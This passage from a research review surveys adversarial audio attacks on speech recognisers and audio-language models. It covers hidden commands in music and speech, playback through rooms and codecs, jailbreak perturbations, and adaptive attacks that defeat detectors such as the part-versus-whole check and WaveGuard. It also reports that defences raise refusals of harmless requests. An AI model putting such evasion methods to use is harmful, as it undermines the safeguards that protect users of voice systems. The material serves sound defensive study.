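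At the medium size, STOI was about 0.90, so people could probably still follow the words, but the low PESQ score suggests obvious distortion. Roh and colleagues write that the music keeps the character of its genre and would not seem obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they do not report a listening test. Listeners in Ettenhofer and colleagues' study could usually pick out the original at a similar ratio.

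Quieter changes can also survive compression, at least with some carriers. Roh and colleagues repeated the attack on 19 music clips using the neural codec DAC instead of EnCodec. The perturbation was about 14 dB below the music rather than 1 dB above it, but only 7 of the 19 attacks worked, compared with all 19 using EnCodec. Six still worked after Opus compression at 64 kbit/s.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

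Playing a clip aloud changes it in ways that are harder to predict than compression. Write h for the room's response to a single click, which is a burst of echoes, and n for background noise. The microphone then receives approximately:

h ∗ (x + δ) + n = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ + n

The symbol ∗ means that every moment of the sound produces its own copy of those echoes. The room affects the carrier and the perturbation in the same way, but echoes from a loud moment of the carrier can mask the perturbation in the quiet moment that follows.

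A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. If the perturbation in the pause after a vowel is 30 dB weaker than the vowel, the vowel's echoes stay louder than the perturbation for 0.21 seconds in a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. With a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, they stay louder for about a third of a second. Echoes therefore fill some of the quiet gaps in speech where a small perturbation has the most influence on a model, while dense music has few such gaps in the first place.

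Small loudspeakers reproduce little bass and distort at high volume. Microphones add noise, and phones often filter what they record. Strengthening a perturbation at low frequencies, as CodecAttack does, could therefore be a poor choice for playback. Roh and colleagues tested only digital delivery.

When Qin and colleagues published their masked attack in 2019, they had tested its robust version only in simulated rooms. That same year, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, played attacked clips through a loudspeaker to a microphone and passed the recordings to Kaldi. They had computed the clips for many simulated rooms, without information about the real one. In a second version, they used measurements of the real room. A clip counted if Kaldi could transcribe the target without a single error:

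| Carrier | Many simulated rooms | Wrong words | Fitted to the real room | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5 of 20 | 42% | 2 of 20 | 65% |
| Music | 1 of 20 | 61% | 2 of 20 | 63% |
| Birdsong | 0 of 20 | 72% | 2 of 20 | 85% |

The evidence for ranking the carriers is thin. Speech did best in the first version, although its vulnerable pauses would suggest otherwise. If speech and music were equally good, a gap at least this large between them would arise by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). All three carriers tied in the second version. By word error rate, speech was also best in the first version but level with music in the second.

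Masking the perturbation with the carrier had a clearer effect. Schönherr and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on speech carriers, with 20 clips each. In the real room, 12 of the 60 clips worked without hearing thresholds, but only 2 did when the attack used thresholds to keep the perturbation inaudible. A perturbation that quiet is easily disrupted by the room's echoes.

The attack could also work without a direct path from loudspeaker to microphone. In one test, the loudspeaker stood outside an office with the door open, and 1 of 20 clips succeeded.

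Commands hidden in music have also worked over the air on commercial assistants. *WaveGuard* reports that 98% of the commands in *Devil's Whisper* (2020) worked on devices such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa. Volume, distance and the brand of loudspeaker could each make the attack fail. All the carriers were music, so the result doesn't show whether speech would have done better or worse.

### Noise played to a current model

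Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks on the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. The first used computed noise alone to make the model write a phrase such as "Hey Qwen". The second added noise to someone's speech to spoil the transcript. Neither used music or everyday sound as a carrier.

The researchers played the noise on a laptop and recorded it on a phone. Noise computed only for the digital file never worked after playback. When they also simulated timing shifts, background noise and missing frequencies while computing it, all ten of the model's outputs contained the target. Those ten outputs came from repeated sampling with one laptop and one phone, so they are weak evidence about other equipment or rooms.

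Playback also used up the attack's margin for further changes. The table shows how often the "Hey Qwen" noise worked after more processing:

| Processing | Digital file | Recording made through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Strongest noise reduction | 70% | 0% |
| Milder noise reduction | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbit/s | 0% | 0% |
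| EnCodec, 24 kbit/s | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec removed the noise's effect on the model even though no carrier masked the noise. Different waveforms can sound like the same hiss to a listener, so a codec can reproduce audible noise that sounds much the same and still destroy the pattern the attack needs. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the processing could allow for it, as CodecAttack later did with EnCodec and Opus.

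In the second attack, when the noise was added directly to the file, louder noise raised the word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. With quieter noise, the rates were only 28% and 21%. The louder noise also disrupted transcription when played through the air, and telling the model to ignore background noise helped only slightly. Sadasivan and colleagues call the sounds stealthy but report no listening test, and nothing masks the noise when the user pauses.

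### Screening the transcript

Many safety filters work on text, so an operator can transcribe incoming audio with a separate recogniser and filter the transcript before the main model answers. This can expose attacks that rely on a false transcript, but it may miss those that act directly on an audio-language model.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* points out that a filter reading the transcripts of its spoken carriers, such as a harmless greeting or a question about the weather, would find nothing to flag. Instrumental music may produce no transcript at all, and a song produces only lyrics.

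A filter that processes the sound itself could in principle do more. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield, a classifier based on Whisper, on spoken harmful requests to ten models. It cut the success rate of attacks that read a jailbreak text aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%. But when the attacker tried many voices, accents and languages, the success rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. VoiceShield also raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 17% to 31%.

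A defensive instruction cut average attack success further, from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the model then refused 46% of harmless requests. Reminders had also weakened AudioJailbreak's benign carriers. Feng and colleagues did not test carriers whose words were harmless, so their figures probably overstate the effectiveness of any defence that depends on recognising a harmful request.

The transcript could be more useful for checking the model's next action. If a caller asks for a balance and the voice agent starts a transfer, the action does not match the request. A voice agent built for speech can also reject clips that contain no speech, which would make music a poor carrier for attacking it. That rule cannot protect a service that labels songs, because its normal input is music. A false label such as "made by a human" also looks just like an ordinary answer.

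### Comparing a part with the whole

Yang and colleagues (not the group that tested silence and noise beside harmful questions) proposed a check that needs no list of forbidden words. The defender transcribes the first half of a clip alone, then compares the result with the beginning of the full clip's transcript. In one clean example, the recogniser transcribed a word as "rats" in the full recording and "raps" in the first half, but the other words matched. In an attacked clip, the full transcript read "this is an adversarial example", while the first half gave "thes on adequate".

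Comparing the transcript of part of a clip with the transcript of the whole clip can reveal an attack because the attacker computed the perturbation for the whole clip. Recognisers use neighbouring sounds to interpret each moment, and cutting the clip removes some of that context. Clean speech usually produces similar words whether or not the clip is cut.

On two speech datasets, the check achieved areas under the curve (AUCs) of 0.930 and 0.936. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Comparing a longer part of the clip, four fifths of it, raised the AUC to as much as 0.969.

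The check also caught every CommanderSong clip that Yang and colleagues tested, so it does not strictly require a speech carrier. It needs a stable transcript of the clean recording. Instrumental music might help the defender, because an unaltered clip should produce no words in either version. Songs with vocals are harder, since a recogniser trained on ordinary speech may mishear sung words differently each time. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean songs, so this result does not show that the check would be usable with music.

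Attackers who know about the check can make both transcripts agree. Yang and colleagues found that this worked fairly well if the attacker knew which part the defender would compare, and less well if the defender chose it at random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then targeted the randomised version, and *WaveGuard* reports that the attack fooled the detector every time with little added perturbation.

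*WaveGuard* transcribes a clip before and after processing the audio, and flags it if the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. The researchers found this defense more robust to an attacker with full knowledge of it when the processing rebuilt the audio from a representation based on hearing or speech, such as a mel spectrogram, than when it used simple filtering or compression.

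CodecAttack shows why compressing audio and checking whether the model's output changes is a doubtful way to detect attacks. On Qwen2-Audio, Opus compression at 128 kbit/s did not change the attack's success rate when the carrier was banking speech, so the output would usually have stayed the same. AAC would have exposed most of those attacks, but far fewer of the attacks hidden in music.

Tests that compare a model's output on part of a recording with its output on the whole work less well for audio-language models, because a correct answer about half a song can differ from a correct answer about all of it. In the 2026 AudioHijack study, Chen and colleagues report that defences based on the prompt, the written response or the model's output probabilities were ineffective. Asking the model to reflect on its response worked better when the misbehaviour was openly malicious, but many responses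 looked harmless.

The model's attention was a more promising signal, because the attack shifted it in a consistent way. A detector based on attention would need a baseline for each kind of carrier, because a request to name a song should draw the model's attention to the music even when nobody has tampered with the audio.

### Removing sound that people cannot hear

*Dompteur* describes a defence meant to make attacks audible rather than prevent them. The defence uses the MPEG-1 model to calculate the hearing threshold for each incoming recording, then deletes every component below it. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers retrained Kaldi on filtered speech so that it would not depend on the deleted sound.

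An ordinary recogniser depends on some of the audio that the filter removes. An unmodified Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when the researchers gave it filtered speech. The retrained version had error rates of 6.1% on filtered speech and 6.3% on unfiltered speech.

The attacker in these tests knew about the filter and took it into account. The designers also tried stricter filters, which deleted everything less than 6 or 12 dB above the threshold. The table shows successful attacks out of 50 and their average segmental signal-to-noise ratio:

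| System attacked | Speech | Music | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 (5.8 dB) | 45 (23.3 dB) | 50 (11.8 dB) |
| Unmodified Kaldi, masked perturbation | 37 (8.7 dB) | 3 (28.1 dB) | 5 (17.8 dB) |
| Filter at the hearing threshold | 50 (3.4 dB) | 50 (26.4 dB) | 50 (9.6 dB) |
| Filter 6 dB above it | 46 (−4.7 dB) | 45 (16.0 dB) | 31 (−2.2 dB) |
| Filter 12 dB above it | 2 (−15.6 dB) | 3 (1.9 dB) | 5 (−12.3 dB) |

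The basic filter did not stop attacks on any carrier, and for music the perturbations were slightly quieter than on the unmodified system. The filter deletes inaudible components of the combined sound but keeps an audible component together with any small change to it, which may explain these results. For example, if the carrier is at 57 dB in a band where the threshold is 53 dB, a perturbation at 45 dB passes through with the carrier. Dense music has many loud components that can carry such changes through the filter.

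The practical difference between carriers was largest at the 6 dB margin. Nearly all attacks on speech and music still worked, but the perturbation was stronger than the speech and 16 dB weaker than the music. The designers attribute music's higher carrier-to-perturbation ratios to its wider range of loudness, and report that the attacked clips sounded similarly distorted for all three carriers.

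With a margin of 12 dB, few attacks worked on any carrier. The paper's main figure, an average noise increase of 24 dB, comes from only two successful speech clips at this setting. At 14 dB, no attack on speech succeeded, but the recogniser's own error rate rose to 7.8%.

The designers recruited 355 people for a listening test. The version of the clip they heard explained 82% of the variation in quality ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These percentages do not measure how audible the attacks were, because the versions included the clean original and a deliberately bad copy, which would produce large differences in ratings on their own.

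Music's advantage as a carrier evidently depends on the setup, which complicates the earlier advice to hide attacks in it. In the 2018 attack on Kaldi, 91 of 100 attempts with music succeeded when the attackers allowed no planned excess over the threshold. In the second row of the table, a similar attack succeeded in only 3 of 50 attempts. The designers stopped each attempt after 2,000 steps, which may explain part of the difference.

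This defence suits a system that only transcribes speech. It removes bass and high frequencies that a model may need if it must also identify music, and the designers did not test that use.

### Which carriers favour the defender

No carrier favours the defender throughout:

| Stage | Easier to defend | Harder to defend | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC compression | English speech | Music | Two of three models, with different targets and perturbation strengths |
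| Opus or MP3 compression | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Three models |
| Playback in a room | Perhaps music and birdsong | Perhaps speech | 20 clips of each; no difference in a second test |
| Transcript screening | Openly harmful speech | Benign speech, music | Mostly reasoning |
| Comparing part with whole | Speech, perhaps instrumental music | Songs with vocals | Measured for speech; reasoning for music |
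| Removing inaudible sound | Speech, birdsong | Music | 50 clips of each on one recogniser |

The operator of a service that accepts only speech can use several of these differences to defend against attacks by rejecting clips without words, comparing actions with the transcript and filtering out sounds people cannot hear. A service that accepts music can do much less of this, and music is also the carrier on which CodecAttack best survived AAC compression.

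These comparisons of carriers do not include steady noise, which should be a revealing case. Its high masking threshold lets it hide a perturbation from listeners, but also lets a codec encode the noise with very few bits. Rain or fan noise may therefore be among the best carriers for an attack on the original file but among the worst for one that must survive compression.

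## What carrier effects show about how encoders represent meaning

In AudioJailbreak, attacks that started from music or sound effects usually did slightly better than attacks that started from speech. That difference could arise at any stage between the waveform and the answer. Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The encoder keeps detail that the ear discards | A perturbation that listeners cannot hear still changes the encoder's input, most of all where the carrier is quiet |
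| The encoder mixes spoken content with acoustic background | The encoder's vectors contain information about the background, and a change of background can change the words the model outputs |
| Speech in the carrier yields features that resist change | A perturbation of a given size moves the encoder's vectors less when the carrier is speech |
| The effect arises in the language model | Perturbations move the encoder's vectors about equally with every carrier, but the answers differ |

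More than one of these can be true. Few experiments test them directly, because most attacks on audio encoders have used only speech as the carrier. Much of the useful evidence comes from studies of how encoders process ordinary sound.

### Detail that the ear discards

Whisper's software measures the power in each mel band, takes the logarithm and then applies a floor. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page, lists these steps, and a copy of the code on Hugging Face has the same floor. If m is the power in one band at one moment, and M is the largest value of log₁₀ m in the clip, the encoder receives:

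input = (max(log₁₀ m, M − 8) + 4) / 4

Eight units of log₁₀ power are 80 dB, so the input includes sound down to 80 dB below the clip's loudest point. No step calculates the masking threshold, which is far higher than this floor. In the worked case at 1 kHz, the threshold was 3.5 dB below a masking noise and 8.4 dB below a masking tone.

An attacker cannot use most of that gap, because the logarithm measures the carrier and the perturbation together. If the two are in phase, the perturbation raises the level in its band by:

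| Perturbation's level below the carrier | Rise in level |
|---|---|
| 3.5 dB | 4.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 0.8 dB |
| 40 dB | 0.09 dB |
| 60 dB | 0.009 dB |

A quiet sound added under a loud one barely changes Whisper's input. The exception is a nearly empty frequency band next to a loud one, where a hidden perturbation can raise the level by 12 dB or more.

A listener can sometimes hear sounds that are missing from Whisper's input. The input's floor depends on the loudest point of the whole clip, whereas masking in the ear lasts at most about 300 milliseconds after a sound stops. If a door slam reaches 100 dB in one band, the floor rises to roughly 20 dB for the entire clip. A listener with good hearing could detect a 10 dB tone at 1 kHz in a digitally silent pause several seconds later, but Whisper's input would not contain it.

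When the carrier is silent, every value before the attack equals a fixed minimum and the spectrogram is blank. Any perturbation above that minimum becomes the loudest point, so it sets M and its pattern fills the 80 dB range. Making the perturbation 20 dB quieter lowers every value by 0.5 but leaves the pattern intact until its faintest parts reach the fixed minimum. The short segments that mute Whisper get only part of this benefit, because the speech that follows usually sets the floor.

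Inaudible detail can help an attacker, but attacks can work without it. They worked against *Dompteur*'s basic filter, which deletes everything below the hearing threshold.

### Gradients concentrated in a few moments

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, measured which moments of a recording matter most while an attack is being computed. Their 100 recordings were harmful spoken requests, not benign carriers. Qwen3-Omni, one of the three models they attacked, divides such a recording into about 60 audio tokens. For each token, they summed the squared gradient over the corresponding stretch of waveform. About ten tokens, 16% of the total, held 90% of this gradient energy.

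The researchers then let the attack change only the stretches with the largest gradients at each step. The success rates for Qwen3-Omni, judged by another model, were:

| Share of tokens changed at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 38% |

Cutting the share to a quarter lowered success more on Qwen2.5-Omni, from 65% to 53%. It made no real difference on LLaMA-Omni (71% and 72%), but 49% of the unaltered requests already succeeded on that model.

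The computation reselected which quarter of the tokens to change at every step, so the final perturbation may cover many more than a quarter. These results therefore do not show that a finished attack can leave three quarters of the recording unchanged. When Fang and colleagues completed an ordinary attack and then deleted all but the most important quarter of the perturbation, success on Qwen3-Omni fell to 1%.

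The logarithm alone could concentrate the gradient energy in a few moments, so this concentration doesn't show that the encoder stores the meaning of a sentence there. At amplitude a, each unit of added amplitude changes the level by 8.7/a decibels, so the squared gradient is proportional to 1/a². Other things being equal, a passage 17 dB quieter than the rest has about 50 times the gradient energy. If such passages made up 16% of a recording, they would hold about 90% of the total, the same share that the researchers measured.

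Pauses and soft consonants are easily 17 dB quieter than vowels, though a pause below Whisper's floor would have no gradient. Matching the high-gradient tokens to the words and pauses in each recording would help separate the two accounts. If most of those tokens fall in quiet passages, the finding is better evidence about the input format than about meaning.

### Background sound and speech in the same vectors

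Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper keeps information about background sound, which many engineers expected a robust speech recogniser to discard. They fed everyday sounds from 50 classes to the largest Whisper model, without retraining it, and trained a linear classifier, known as a *probe*, on the encoder's vectors. Using only the last layer's vectors, the probe identified 87.0% of the sounds.

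Combining vectors from all layers gave an accuracy of 90.2% for Whisper, 82.2% for a large HuBERT model and 78.5% for a version of the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 trained to cope with noise. In the other recognisers tested, deeper layers held less information about background sound. Whisper retained this information through its final layer, even though its only training labels were transcripts.

Gong and colleagues propose that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then transcribes the speech accordingly. As evidence, they show that Whisper tends to be most robust to the kinds of noise that the probe can identify. This correlation doesn't establish causation, because a sound unlike speech could be both easy to identify and less damaging to a transcript. The probe was also trained on sounds without speech, so its results cannot show that a background changes the vectors for the words.

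Probes can also mislead when two properties occur together. A probe that appears to detect music, for instance, might be detecting steady loudness. To address this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead predict a model's vectors from known properties of the input and compare how much each property contributes. In their tests, the influence of the speaker's identity varied strongly with how developers had trained the model. The same method could measure how much a musical background contributes to the vectors for speech.

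*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained *sparse autoencoders* on small versions of Whisper and HuBERT. A sparse autoencoder represents each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the sound. Some of the features found corresponded to laughter, sighs, and the start and end of speech. In Whisper, features specialised for music accounted for about 20% to 28% of the activity measured over whole clips, compared with at most about 13% for those specialised for speech.

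Individual speech sounds were spread over many features. Erasing the letter "A" from recordings of people reading the alphabet required removing 19% of the 6,144 features in the tested layer of Whisper or HuBERT. Other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% had been removed. In text models, removing a few dozen features can erase a concept. The encoder therefore keeps vowels partly separate, but a perturbation that disturbs one sound can disturb others through many features.

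The best evidence that background sound affects a model's words comes from a study without any attack. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) gave Whisper 26,963 clips that contained no speech. The largest model's own confidence checks would have let a transcript through for 86.88% of them. A linear classifier could predict which clips these were from the encoder's vectors, and did so better in deeper layers.

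The researchers then shifted the features linked to false speech, which reduced the rate to 27.33% for the largest model and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small one, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. Nobody had designed the clips to fool Whisper, so this shows that ordinary background sound can produce words through the encoder. The fluent wording presumably comes from the decoder, since earlier work summarised in *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper's decoder acts mainly as a weak language model.

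A similar experiment in *AudioSAE* may indicate how closely speech and background overlap. A moderate shift cut the rate of false speech from 37% to 11% on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as strong almost eliminated false speech but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. However, a shift that strong in any direction might ruin a recogniser, so a random shift of equal strength would be the natural control.

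In audio-language models, the projector could in principle separate content from background before the language model receives them. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes an attempt on Qwen2-Audio that retrained only the projector, rewarding it for keeping the speaking style and penalising it for keeping the content. On a scale from 0 (no shared information) to 1 (complete overlap), the content score fell from 0.234 to 0.203, but the style score also fell, from 0.006 to 0.004.

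The researchers argue that a linear projector cannot separate signals that the encoder has already entangled. That is true if content and style occupy the same directions in the encoder's output, but the experiment did not establish that they do. The training method may have failed to find a good projector, and there was very little measurable style information to begin with.

### How far speech resists a perturbation

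Speech resists random noise well, but this would explain a difference between carriers only if speech also resisted *computed* perturbations better than music or rain does.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) come closest to measuring this in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. They recorded a synthetic voice speaking a command and noted the vectors that Qwen2-Audio's encoder produced for it. Then, without using the language model, they computed one universal perturbation that pushed the encoder's vectors for many ordinary recordings towards those for the command.

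The test covered 1,000 new recordings from each of three speech collections. An attack counted as a success if Qwen2-Audio transcribed exactly the command, apart from alternative spellings of "Qwen":

| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0% |
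| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0% |

Any resistance from these recordings was too weak to stop a perturbation computed without knowledge of the words it had to override. The perturbation was probably audible, however. It had the same amplitude limit as the quieter segments that muted Whisper, and Ziv and colleagues compared spectrograms instead of asking listeners. Their test also shows only that the attack can control the transcript, not that it can make the model carry out a command.

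The differences between the collections do not measure resistance either. One-second keywords give the attacker fewer words to override but also less time, and they were the worst carriers for two of the commands and the best for the third. A more informative experiment would use music and rain of equal length and power, and measure the distance between the encoder's vectors and the target. This would show how much each carrier resists before the language model has any influence.

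This attack also shows a limit on what any successful attack can reveal about meaning. The perturbation made ordinary speech produce vectors like those of "unlock the door", and the language model responded as it would to the spoken words. But the attackers searched for that perturbation, and the encoder may never process natural sound in the same way. The hallucination study is stronger evidence of how the encoder normally works because it began with recordings that already caused Whisper to make errors.

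### Whether perturbations resemble speech

Perhaps perturbations work because the encoder detects faint speech in them that people miss. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) studied what speech-like content the perturbations of universal audio jailbreaks carry. They measured the encoder's attention and found that frequencies from 1 to 8 kHz were important. That range is too wide to show whether the encoder is detecting speech, since it covers seven eighths of the frequencies in a recording sampled at 16 kHz.

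Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, tested such frequency claims more closely. (They are not the groups behind AudioHijack and AudioJailbreak.) They attacked Qwen2-Audio with 520 harmful spoken requests, using a version of AdvWave that adds a perturbation to the whole recording. The attack raised the success rate from 0.8% to 76.7%. They then deleted one frequency band at a time from the perturbation, leaving the speech unchanged.

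One test divided the spectrum into eight standard bands. Deleting the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%, and deleting the lowest cut it to 24%. The high frequencies seem to matter most, but they also contained more of the perturbation's energy, and energy alone predicted the bands' order of importance almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.95). A second test used a different automated judge and eight bands of equal energy. Deleting any one band left a success rate between 7% and 16%.

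The perturbation therefore seems to depend on many frequencies at once. In a small test with 20 requests, new perturbations confined to one or two bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, while those confined to about half of the spectrogram's bins, scattered at random, averaged 86%. Deleting a narrow band near 7.7 kHz, one of 16 bands of equal energy, left only 10% success, but this result remains open because the researchers had no matched control at that resolution.

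These results do not show that the perturbation resembles speech. About 77% of its energy was above 1 kHz, compared with 87.5% for noise with equal power at all frequencies. But speech also covers a wide range of frequencies, so the perturbation could still contain faint speech. A more direct test would be to remove the carrier and see whether several recognisers transcribe the same words from the perturbation alone.

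### Encoder or language model

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, compared attacks aimed at successive stages of VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. Each attack used one perturbation for many soundtracks and aimed only to spoil correct answers. The researchers computed the perturbations in this table on general videos, then tested them on new general videos and on musical performances:

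| What the attack tried to change | General videos | Musical performances |
|---|---|---|
| The audio encoder's vectors | 89.1% | 12.9% |
| Attention to the audio | 56.2% | 9.8% |
| Attention to the video | 18.7% | 7.9% |
| The pattern of attention | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| The language model's internal vectors | 15.1% | 10.3% |
| The probability of the right answer | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| All of these | 96.0% | 13.8% |

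Hussain and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a critical weak point. Their attack on the encoder was much more successful than their attack on the right answer's probability, even though its perturbation was quieter relative to the soundtrack, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 dB compared with −11.5 dB. Both perturbations were still stronger than the soundtrack, so neither result concerns a small change.

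The comparison also held the amount of computation fixed. When the researchers ran the attack on the right answer's probability for longer, its success rate passed 80%. The 10.3% in the table is low because the attack was slow to compute, not because the stage was hard to attack. The attack may be slow because gradients from the answer have to pass back through the whole language model before they reach the sound.

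An encoder attack computed on general videos had little effect on musical performances. A perturbation computed on musical performances made 89.1% of correct answers there wrong, but only 2.3% on general videos. This suggests that the perturbation had adapted to the kind of sound already in the encoder's input. The questions also differed between the two collections, so sound may not account for the whole gap. Because all seven attacks changed 8% to 14% of the answers about music, some of those answers might have changed with any added noise.

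In the October audit of Qwen2-Audio, Chen and colleagues measured how far the language model's vectors for the audio moved when they deleted each band, and whether the attack failed. After they adjusted for the band's energy and the request, larger movements were associated with attack failure at every layer. The coefficient rose from 0.63 at the language model's input to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32.

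The researchers found no layer that caused the effect, though that pattern might suggest that the attack takes effect deep in the language model. For 12 requests, they copied the audio's vectors from a successful attack into a run with a missing band. Copying them at the entrance to the language model restored the attack in 83% of cases, but copying them at layers 18 to 30 never did. This doesn't locate the effect in the encoder either, because all the audio information passes through the entrance, so restoring it there should bring back most attacks. By the later layers, the model has already passed information from the audio to the positions where it writes the answer.

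*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) studies a model without an audio encoder, in which the language model itself has to turn sound into phonetic information. In a model with a separate encoder, the encoder may have already done this, so probing the language model's layers cannot reveal where it happens. Comparing carriers on an encoder-free model would be a good way to test whether their effects require an encoder.

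Some evidence points to the language model. In AudioJailbreak, speech, music and sound effects all produced the fixed sentence every time on Qwen2-Audio, but their success rates differed once the researchers added text to the prompt. The encoder receives only sound, so the added text could not have changed its output. The language model must therefore have determined which attacks still worked, although differences in the encoder's output may have made some carriers more robust than others. *Acoustic Interference* also found that restoring internal activations from a text-only run brought back the model's preference for refusing.

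The encoder-only attack controlled the transcript by changing only the encoder's output, which rules out the strongest version of the language-model explanation. A weaker version is still possible, in which the encoder passes the perturbation on to the language model, where its effect competes with those of the carrier's words, the prompt and the model's safety training. This version best fits the jailbreak results because a jailbreak, unlike a transcription attack, must overcome the model's training to refuse.

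### Weak transfer between encoders

A perturbation that moves one encoder towards "gunshot" usually doesn't move others the same way, which suggests that different encoders don't use the same code for meaning. In *SOUNDBREAK*, a perturbation computed for VideoLLaMA2's encoder lowered the similarity between clean and attacked vectors (1 means the same direction) to 0.50 on that encoder, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 on the encoders of Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. Attacks computed for the two Qwen encoders are less informative because they lowered similarity only to 0.74 and 0.93 even on their own targets.

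The perturbations in the frequency audit also failed to transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction. Both models take a 128-band log-mel spectrogram, so the input format alone cannot explain why these attacks work. If it did, more of them should have transferred. However, LLaMA-Omni is a poor test case because it answered 41% of the unaltered harmful requests.

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) studied how attacks transfer among encoders explicitly trained to represent meaning. Contrastive language-audio pretraining (CLAP) trains an audio encoder and a text encoder together so that a recording and its caption receive similar vectors. Developers have built many systems on a few public versions of CLAP. The researchers computed attacks on four of these versions, without querying the systems they were targeting, and then tested the attacks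 on those systems.

One attack added a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other used an audio generator to make a new sound of the same kind, such as a different gunshot, that CLAP would place in the wrong category. The table shows how many everyday sounds the systems misclassified after the attack, out of those they had classified correctly before:

| System | Relation to the attacked encoders | Perturbation | New sound |
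|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Uses one of them unchanged | 71.2% | 88.0% |
| Pengi | Uses a CLAP encoder with further training | 49.8% | 86.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Uses a CLAP encoder trained independently | 18.3% | 69.2% |

The perturbation's effect shrank as the encoders became less closely related. On Audio Flamingo 2, it produced the attacker's chosen category only 3.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for new sounds and 2% for a random choice among the 50 categories. When the task was to find a recording that matched a written description, the independently trained encoder ranked the attacker's new sound among the top ten results in 52.0% of searches, compared with 6.1% for the perturbation.

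New sounds may transfer better because they contain real acoustic cues. Some gunshots sound like hammer blows, and two separately trained encoders could confuse them for the same reason a person would. Torp and colleagues discarded a new sound unless at least one of two other audio models was 90% confident that it still belonged to its original category. That check is weaker than asking people, so some of the sounds may have been ambiguous. The new sounds also replace the carrier entirely, and the study did not cover speech recognisers or models built for music.

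Attacks that only destroy information appear to transfer more easily. The perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on two speech encoders also disrupted seven other recognisers. Speech encoders may share weak points that let an attack make words unreadable, even if steering each encoder towards a chosen meaning requires a different perturbation.

Weak transfer is evidence against a shared code, but not strong evidence. A 15-second clip has 240,000 samples, and an attack searches for the rare combination of changes that affects one encoder most. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√240,000, or 0.002. Two encoders could agree about every natural recording and still have almost unrelated weak points, because training on natural sound does little to constrain how they respond to such unusual changes.

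*AudioSAE* compares HuBERT and Whisper without using attacks. A sparse autoencoder trained on HuBERT's last layer produced 6,144 features, of which only about 180 had a close match in Whisper's last layer. More than 3,100 had a close match in a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same HuBERT layer. Yet features from the two models identified the speech sound being spoken 89% and 92% of the time, by a lenient test that required only one active feature to be right. The two encoders evidently hold much of the same information about speech but arrange it differently, as the weak transfer of steering attacks also suggests.
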